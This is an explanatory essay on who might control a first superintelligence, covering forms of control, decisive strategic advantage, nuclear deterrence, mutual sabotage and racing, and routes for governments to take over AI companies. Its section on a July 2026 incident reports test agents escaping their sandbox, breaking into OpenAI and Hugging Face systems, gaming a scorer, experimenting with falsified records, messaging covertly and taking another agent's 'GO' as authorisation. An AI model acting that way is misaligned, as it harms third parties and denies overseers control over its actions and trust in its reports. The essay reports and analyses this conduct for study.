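# Who could control the first superintelligence, and what world order would follow

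## What it means to control a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. No one has publicly shown that such a system exists, but senior people at the largest AI companies expect one soon. Researchers in AI safety, international relations and political theory ask what would happen if one company, government or smaller group got one first and could direct it. They worry about the power this would bring, because rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order. A ruler with a machine that did their work would depend on them much less. How much power control would bring, who is likely to get it and what order they would set up all depend on what it means to control such a system.

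### Basic terms

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model, though the original owner keeps it too. To do anything, the weights must be run on compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and training a new frontier model takes a great deal of it. An agent is a model with access to tools that it can use to run programs, search files and carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

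Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions of the threshold vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at parity with the most competent humans, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets it at the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Companies use the term in their own ways. OpenAI, for example, said that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Superintelligence is well beyond any of these thresholds, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

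The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because AI can speed up AI research. AI systems help write the code and run the experiments that produce better AI systems, which then do a larger share of the next round. Researchers call the resulting period of rapid progress an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could improve the design and manufacture of chips, and that each success attracts more investment. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The growth rate of the combined total is an average of the two rates, weighted by size, so AI's growth has little effect on it while AI does little of the work but dominates once AI does about half. They conclude that a century of technological progress could happen in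 less than ten years.

This conclusion holds only if thinking is what limits research. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments take time. The speed matters a great deal for control because legislatures, courts and rival companies would have time to respond to whoever is ahead if the step took ten years, but might not if it took a few months.

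Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what its holder wants, whether or not that is good for others. The holder is the person or body whose instructions the first superintelligence carries out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which the harm comes from the user's intention and the system may work exactly as its designers planned, from misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that people did not intend. Intent alignment prevents this kind of misalignment but not misuse, so an intent-aligned superintelligence held by a dictator would obey the dictator.

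### The frontier in late 2026

Three US companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable AI systems on public sale, and all three released new flagship models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in between. Fable 5.2 scored 65, Astra 62 and Carbon 60 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one score, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press. None of the three has much of a lead by that measure, though the index leaves out models that companies keep in house.

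The pace is harder to judge than the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a flagship that was less than eleven weeks old, and OpenAI claims better results on demanding tasks in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Early testers were unimpressed. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without evident progress, 极客公园 reported. Longer trends are better evidence than any single release. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, found that the computation in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and that refinements after the main training run added perhaps another factor of three. Their combined effect is equivalent to training compute growing more than thirtyfold a year. These estimates are rough. For 2022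 to 2024, the 90% interval for the growth of computation alone runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The feedback behind an intelligence explosion may already have begun. AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably the early stages of that feedback. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra covers the threat of AI self-improvement alongside biological and cyber threats, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

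Forecasts of superintelligence differ by decades. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his statement alongside an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. No one had verified the proof at that point. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks superhuman AI could appear within the next fifteen months, though he stressed that this was his own view and not his employer's. By contrast, a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly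 all tasks by 2047, and that milestone is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

Neither group deserves full trust. People inside the companies see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but their business depends on high expectations. The survey is three years old, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have come down quickly since. Informed people take seriously the possibility that a superintelligence will arrive within two years, and also that it will take twenty.

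### Possession, command and authority

People often mean different things by "control" of a superintelligence. One is possession, which means having the weights and enough compute to run them. Another is command, which means the system carries out your instructions. A third is authority, the legal or political power to direct those who command it.

In ordinary business, the three stay close together. A company owns its models, and its engineers operate them and answer to its board and the law. Customers have a weaker form of control than any of these. None of the November flagships in TecAdmin's list is available for download, so customers send requests to a model on terms the company can change. Anthropic sells one version of its newest model to the public and another, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified. Customers can instruct a model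 without possessing it, and the company can end their access by closing their accounts.

Five cases pull the three kinds of control apart.

| Case | Possession | Command | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has the weights but no data centre | Incomplete: weights without compute | None until the model runs | None |
| A chief executive acts against the board | The company | The chief executive, while access lasts | The board, and the state above it |
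| A government seizes a laboratory but cannot run its models | The government | No one, until skilled staff cooperate | The government |
| A system is secretly loyal to one engineer | The company | The engineer | The board, on paper |
| A system obeys no one | The company, at first | No one | The board and the state, without effect |

Someone who steals a superintelligent model's weights still needs chips to run them. A few rented chips might run a few slow copies, while the company that trained the model can run a great many, so the company could have vastly more usable intelligence even though both have identical files. The company also keeps its own copy, so a thief who found enough computing power would at best become a second holder, and would still have to get the model to follow the thief's instructions.

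The quarrel between the chief executive and the board is more troubling because it can begin without anyone breaking the law. Boards can dismiss chief executives today because everyone else in the company stops taking orders from the person dismissed. Suppose now that AI agents do most of the company's work and take instructions from whoever has the right credentials. The dismissal then has no effect until the credentials are revoked, and that job may belong to someone who reports to the chief executive, or to another AI agent. The board's power would then depend on whether the company's engineers had set up the agents to recognise its authority.

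In the third case, the government has soldiers in the building and legal title to the chips, but it doesn't know how to operate the system. Its authority gives it a strong claim to command the system, but not the ability to do so. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the government can offer the engineers money or threaten them with prison, and a very capable model might need little expert help to run. But the engineers can also stall or leave, and the government could lose its lead if this delays it by some months during an intelligence explosion.

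Secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI to serve someone other than its declared users or owners, is the case where it is hardest to tell who controls the system. If an AI is secretly loyal to an engineer at the company that owns it, it behaves like any other system as long as the engineer and the company want the same thing, and everybody believes the company controls it. The loyalty shows only when the two give conflicting orders. This suggests testing for control in general by checking whose instructions the AI follows when instructions conflict, since obedience when nobody disagrees proves very little.

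Of the three, only command makes someone a holder. Possession and authority are ways to gain command or take it from someone else, and either can fail. If a system obeys no one, the company may still have the weights and the board may still pass resolutions, but neither will change what the system does. For several days in July 2026, the most prominent AI company in the world was in roughly that position with many of its own agents.

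### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release and that was running with weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

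Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, went to OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

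The agents had an oddly small goal. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they looked for ways to make an automated scorer accept a false solution. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most of them did not need to, according to OpenAI, because they already had an answer that would have passed. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

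In their written reasoning, some agents noted that the attack was probably outside their task and carried on. Others refused to take part. One agent stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An instruction from another agent, rather than a human, had overridden OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI lists this readiness to adopt other agents' goals among the four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible and communicating without authorisation.

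Throughout, OpenAI had the weights, owned or rented the compute and had full legal authority over the project, but it did not know what was going on. In late May, a team inside the company had seen an agent using a message board, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. In early July, OpenAI repaired the damage to one of its systems, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. It then resumed the tests, and the agents built a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. A day later, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline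 of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

Possession still let OpenAI intervene. Once it understood the situation, it stopped the test runs, quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its largest training runs, none of which it could have done to a model in someone else's data centre. But a system that takes over the machines it runs on threatens possession as well as command, and by 19 July agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

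The episode is limited evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were far from superintelligent and got in each other's way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, adds that agents experimented with falsifying their own records but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The failure was also partly due to neglect. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product, and that monitoring the company already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These figures come from OpenAI alone, and checking them was outside the scope of the independent investigation. The investigators spent only six days on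 site, relied on data that OpenAI supplied, and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they themselves call often unreliable. Still, OpenAI and the investigators agree on the central finding, which shows that a company can own a system and have every legal right to direct it, yet fail to control it.

### A superintelligence without a holder

The first superintelligence may not be under any human's control. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state could use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage and replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy under itself, but they warn that a superintelligence beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found the field, told European leaders in Dublin that a superintelligent system would control its makers, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът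 на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian news report. He argued that an intelligent system need not share human goals, and that researchers have no reliable way to guarantee that it will.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. The two authors caution that this proves little, because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. A company's capacity for control on a given day can also be well below what its best tools would allow.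 In July, OpenAI had monitoring that would have caught the agents but had not switched it on for those tests.

Some researchers have estimated the danger. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. Lin sees a roughly 20% chance that AI removes humans from decision-making altogether, and considers it less likely that AI kills them, according to UNIAN. These are personal judgements about different events, so averaging them would be a mistake, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check them against. Still, people who know the technology well take seriously the possibility that no human will control a superintelligence, and some consider it about as likely as not.

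There are also intermediate cases. A system might obey for a year and then stop. Or people might keep giving the orders but rely on the system so heavily for information, advice and carrying out every decision that they could no longer refuse its recommendations. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this kind of gradual loss of human agency, which would not require a dramatic event. A leader in that position would appear to outsiders to hold control, and might believe it too for some time.

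The scenarios below assume that someone controls the first superintelligence, and that its intent alignment is good enough for it to carry out instructions as that person means them. Readers who think this unlikely will find the scenarios less likely too. The assumption is still worth making, because solving alignment would not settle who controls the superintelligence or what they use it for. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the common view that everything depends on alignment, and they list human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" as a danger separate from takeover by the AI. Better intent alignment makes it more likely that someone will be in command, and gives that person's aims more influence over what happens next.

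## Whether the first holder could dominate everyone else

Even with full command of the first superintelligence, its holder would face other states with armies, in some cases nuclear weapons, and AI systems that might be only a few months behind. Some analysts think the holder could overcome all of this, while others doubt that it could overcome even a small nuclear arsenal. They disagree about how fast a lead in AI would grow and how useful it would be against existing weapons.

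### Decisive advantage, hegemony and temporary leads

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others even if they resist together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in discussions of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition under which the lead must be large enough for "complete world domination".

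Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be able to dominate everyone else but might choose not to, so the advantage doesn't guarantee a singleton. A singleton could also form without one leader gaining such an advantage, if states agreed to set up a world government that no one could challenge.

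Being the world's strongest state falls well short of dominating everyone else. The United States has been the strongest since the Cold War ended, yet it has not been able to make North Korea, which has 7% of its population, give up its nuclear weapons. A temporary lead also falls short. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not take over the world in that time.

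*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for power gained through AI. A state has "subnuclear dominance" when it can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly" when it can overturn deterrence as well. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

The argument that the first holder would get one has four premises:

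1. A small lead in AI grows into a large one.
2. The leader can turn more capable AI into military, economic and cyber power.
3. Rivals can neither catch up nor stop the leader in time.
4. The leader uses its advantage to dominate the others.

Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine and illustrate it by quoting people including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a 24% chance.

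### Whether a small lead grows

Once AI systems do most AI research, a developer's pace depends on the quality of the best AI available to it. The leader has the best AI, so it moves fastest and pulls further ahead. On this view, described by Amadori and colleagues, the gap can only widen, and at an ever greater rate. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with its owner running 10,000 copies. Even if this speeds up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

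Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In November 2026 the three leading companies' flagship models were nearly tied, which is evidence against the prediction, though only weak evidence if AI has barely begun to speed up its own development.

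In a hypothetical example, a leader is four months ahead of its rival, and both have been progressing at the same pace. The leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to make the leader's progress five times as fast. The rival reaches the same stage four months later and speeds up by the same factor. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, starting when the leader speeds up.

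| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The gap grows from 4 to 20 months of progress at the old pace and stays there, although the rival is still four months behind by the calendar. As long as both follow the same path, the gap is the delay multiplied by the current pace.

The leader's relative advantage keeps growing only if capability doubles faster and faster. If capability doubled every four months, a leader four months ahead would always be twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time then shrank to one month, the same four-month lead would make the leader sixteen times as capable. An intelligence explosion might keep shortening the doubling time for a while, but progress would eventually have to slow down, and if the leader reached a plateau, its rival would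 get there four months later. A small lead can therefore become very large, but it may not stay large for long, so the leader would have to use it before the rival caught up.

Theft could shorten that period, and some researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If the rival in the example steals the leader's weights after two months, the gap falls from 12 months to zero. The rival then keeps up if it has as much compute as the leader. If it has less and manages only three times the old pace, the gap grows by two months every month and is 20 months wide after ten months. The rival would then need to steal again, and the leader would probably be guarding its weights better after the first theft.

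Factories and testing would slow both sides, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If these delays limit both sides to twice the old pace, the gap in the example grows only from four to eight months. If every new weapon takes two years to build, no matter how good the design is, the leader gets each one four months before its rival, and the rival has two years to notice the factory.

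One side may build faster than the other, though. A country that builds in one year what takes its rival three has a far larger advantage than a four-month lead in research would give it. Fearon suspects that the most important military effects of AI will come from making defence industries more efficient, and he thinks these gains depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

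### From capability to power

Unlike earlier military inventions, superintelligence could speed up all the later ones. According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents of the dominance doctrine expect it to provide, among other things, new weapons of mass destruction, better missile defences, large coordinated drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

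Cortés had better weapons than the Aztecs, but he also had many thousands of local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. The first holder of a superintelligence might likewise gain more from promising other countries medicines and growth than from new weapons. If it did, those countries would not all resist it together.

Economic power would come from automated labour. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's strength to depend on how many advanced chips it has, because each chip can run AI workers. Fearon replies that a government cannot solve most problems of production by thinking, because people in different organisations have conflicting interests and private information, and a superintelligence could not end their disagreements. His reply is persuasive for an economy in which people still do most of the work. It becomes less persuasive as robots and AI agents that obey one owner replace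 those people, since fewer people would need to agree.

Cyber power would probably come first, because it needs no new factories and, as the Hugging Face incident showed, no superintelligence. Fearon accepts that a state able to find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling an enemy's communications would gain a great deal in conventional war, at least in the short run. But if both sides had such tools, he expects commanders would be more reluctant to start a war, because they could not be sure their own systems would work.

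He also guesses that AI will favour defenders on the ground, because attackers have to move and expose themselves to better surveillance and targeting. But that guess is about two sides with similar AI, so it gives little reason to think that a country without a superintelligence could defend itself against one.

### Nuclear deterrence

A state that leads in AI could not dominate everyone else while other states could still destroy its cities. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Without an ally, North Korea would once have been helpless against a determined great power. Its small nuclear arsenal now protects it from invasion by countries with vastly larger economies, and further growth in those economies would not change this.

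To escape nuclear retaliation, the first holder of superintelligence would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop almost everything they fired. Both are extremely hard against a state that has prepared for them. A disarming strike has to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that no one can test together in realistic conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike depends on 1,000 independent steps that each work 99.9% of the time. The whole strike would then succeed only 37% of the time. Even if each step worked 99.99% of the time, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that some weapons survived.

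The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, moving its forces at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. None of this requires a superintelligence. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a perfect analyst cannot predict the choice, because it is not made until the coin lands. A rival can also get around missile defence by delivering nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon points to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, which seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

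Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers or by making an effective missile shield possible. They add that no one can yet foresee some future weapons. Aschenbrenner goes further, and claims in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

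Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat, such as viruses before modern medicine, can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

This is a good reason not to rule out the possibility, but it gives no reason to expect a disarming strike to work. It also leaves out that the leader would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan. The greater danger may be a holder who trusts the superintelligence enough to act on its assurance that the plan will succeed.

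Fearon concedes that he has no answer to one possibility, that AI could control the minds of generals and leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which shows that AI persuasion is no longer a distant prospect. But winning arguments is much easier than making an officer betray his country, and a government can limit who talks to its officers and require several of them to agree before acting.

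Nuclear deterrence also protects less than the debate sometimes suggests. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest rely on allies or on the restraint of stronger powers, and a leader with subnuclear dominance might subdue many of them without having to confront a nuclear-armed state. Even for nuclear states, deterrence works best against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage. A government will accept a high risk to avoid being overthrown. It is less likely to threaten nuclear war because a rival's economy is growing too fast, or because the rival is building on the high seas or in space, where no one owns the resources. A leader that avoided provoking a crisis might outgrow its rivals until nuclear weapons were their only remaining strength.

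### Preventive attack and mutual sabotage

Rivals might not wait for the leader to get that far. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a decisive shift in power. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, otherwise a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, which suggests that governments find it very hard to launch a preventive attack even when they are afraid.

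Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt in the case of AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again, especially if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

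Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were not technically feasible. So even if Fearon is right that AI will not defeat nuclear deterrence, a war could still start because a leader believes it will.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that seeks a strategic monopoly must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they face disaster whether or not it keeps control of its AI. The rivals would begin with espionage and then secretly interfere with the AI's training. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on them, and as a last resort threats against targets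 unrelated to AI.

The leader would find it hard to protect itself. Data centres above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. An underground centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that mutual sabotage already describes the major powers' situation, but they want states to stabilise it with clear rules for escalation, inspections and data centres far from cities. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, so they see it as a way to buy time.

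The idea has many critics. Those cited by Rendall and colleagues include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine the risks of preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

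The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after its rival launches missiles, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must notice that the rival is close. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked another company. A foreign intelligence service would have to detect such activity faster and from outside, and decide whether a data centre full of ordinary commercial work was also being used to seek dominance. If it waited too long, the rival might already have several copies of the finished model.

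Sabotage is easy to hide because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training often goes wrong without any outside interference. But a government that blames its failures on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve, so secret sabotage doesn't deter it. An open attack would show that resolve more clearly but carry a greater risk of war.

The leader could also discourage its rivals from attacking. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to do this: protect the target, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something that makes restraint more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage that no one can trace. Sharing technology or accepting inspections might work better, but a leader who gives up enough to reassure everyone may no longer be able to dominate them. In the same collection, Miles Brundage would tie any threat of force to agreed safety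 standards, so that a government would know in advance what it had to do to avoid an attack.

Sabotage can matter even if it is unreliable, because a leader planning a two-year project has to consider whether it will survive that long. A two-month project gives rivals much less time to disrupt it. Mutual sabotage is therefore most plausible if progress is slow or depends on huge new data centres, and least plausible if a sudden intelligence explosion happens on hardware the leader already has.

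### Racing or pausing

Belief in a decisive advantage can itself cause a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to study two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both sides, a figure they estimated from surveys in which researchers gave widely different answers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The winner takes everything if W is 1, and losing is as good as winning if W is 0. C is the harm from a catastrophe.

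A simplified case, not taken from the preprint, shows how these numbers interact. Suppose a state that is behind would certainly win if it raced while the leader paused, and would certainly lose if both paused. Racing then pays better when

0.85 − 0.15C > 1 − W

If the winner takes everything, the state races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good. If the winner takes less (W = 0.7), the threshold drops to about 3.7, so the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough to keep the state from racing.

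The full model has four outcomes. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to overtake. Because of this last possibility, a responsible leader cannot count on being able to slow down once it is safely ahead. Governments know their own values of W and C far less precisely than the model assumes, so it is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting what they will do.

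Rendall and colleagues argue against racing for a decisive advantage on three grounds. At most one side can win, so a government that starts a race may lose it. A race could lead to war. It would also divert time and money from making AI safe, so whoever finished first might have a superintelligence that obeyed no one.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A leader with a temporary advantage has a strong reason to use it, because a rival may otherwise reach the same level a few months later and threaten the leader. Amadori and colleagues describe how a leader could use threats or force to stop all other AI programmes, which would make its position permanent. Even a cautious leader might conclude that this was safer than trusting several rivals with superintelligence.

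Some proponents of an American lead expect something milder than domination. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and others a deal once they can see that they will lose. The United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept limits on AI in return. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable harm. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. A deal that the weaker side cannot refuse and only the stronger side can enforce comes close to a singleton, whatever the stronger side intends.

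The American nuclear monopoly is the best historical evidence that the first holder might not dominate everyone else. For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. But it had few bombs at first, a tired population and an army that was going home, so it is hard to say how much of this was moral restraint. A superintelligence might remove such practical obstacles but leave the moral ones, and restraint would then depend far more on who held it. A president who needed the consent of a legislature and an army would face objections that a chief executive with obedient machines would not, and a leader who believed he had a sacred mission might not recognise any objection.

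### One dominant power or several

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. If progress were ten times faster, the four-month delay in the worked example would equal 40 months of progress at the earlier pace. The survey finding makes a large lead more plausible, but it concerns only the pace of technology and does not show whether the leader could keep that lead or how many powers would remain at the end.

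Strategists disagree widely. Aschenbrenner expects the first holder to defeat its rivals easily, while Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify panic. Fearon is more convincing about a quick military victory over a prepared nuclear power, because that would require thousands of untested things to go right at once. His argument applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons, or to a leader patient enough to outgrow its rivals over ten or twenty years.

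Forecasts of a "multipolar" future are therefore hard to interpret unless they define the term. One power might control most of the world's industry and set the rules for most countries, while a handful of nuclear states kept little besides their independence. A forecaster would call that multipolar if the test was whether anyone had conquered the world, but for people in countries without nuclear weapons, life might be much the same as if someone had.

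## A government as the holder

Governments can tax, regulate and prosecute the companies most likely to build a superintelligence, but a government becomes the holder only when the system follows the government's instructions. If a private company builds the first one, the government would have to use its legal authority to gain command of the system to become the holder. The United States and China would do this in very different ways.

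### Routes from a company to the state

The mildest way for a government to obtain a superintelligence is through a contract with the company that built it. The company sells access to its model, or installs a copy on the government's own networks, and the contract sets out what officials may do with it. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that such arrangements will become much closer, with the US government deeply involved in building AGI by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies.

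Regulation gives a state only limited control over a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before their public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Even a compulsory scheme would only let officials stop a model, not make it work for them. The remaining routes are more coercive, and some have a firmer legal basis than others.

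| Route | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Routine, on negotiated terms | Routine, but refusing is risky |
| Regulation | Voluntary examination before release (2026) | Compulsory security assessments for many public AI services (2023) |
| Emergency powers | Defense Production Act (1950) | National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) |
| Nationalisation | Needs a statute and compensation; wartime control of the railways, 1917–20 | Takeover of private industry in the 1950s |
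| State project | Manhattan Project | Nuclear weapons programme from the 1950s |
| Seizure without a statute | Supreme Court reversed Truman's seizure of steel mills (1952) | No independent court to reverse it |

The Defense Production Act lets the president make firms accept government orders and fill them first. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model without its safeguards. The company could argue that the government was demanding a new product rather than priority for an existing one.

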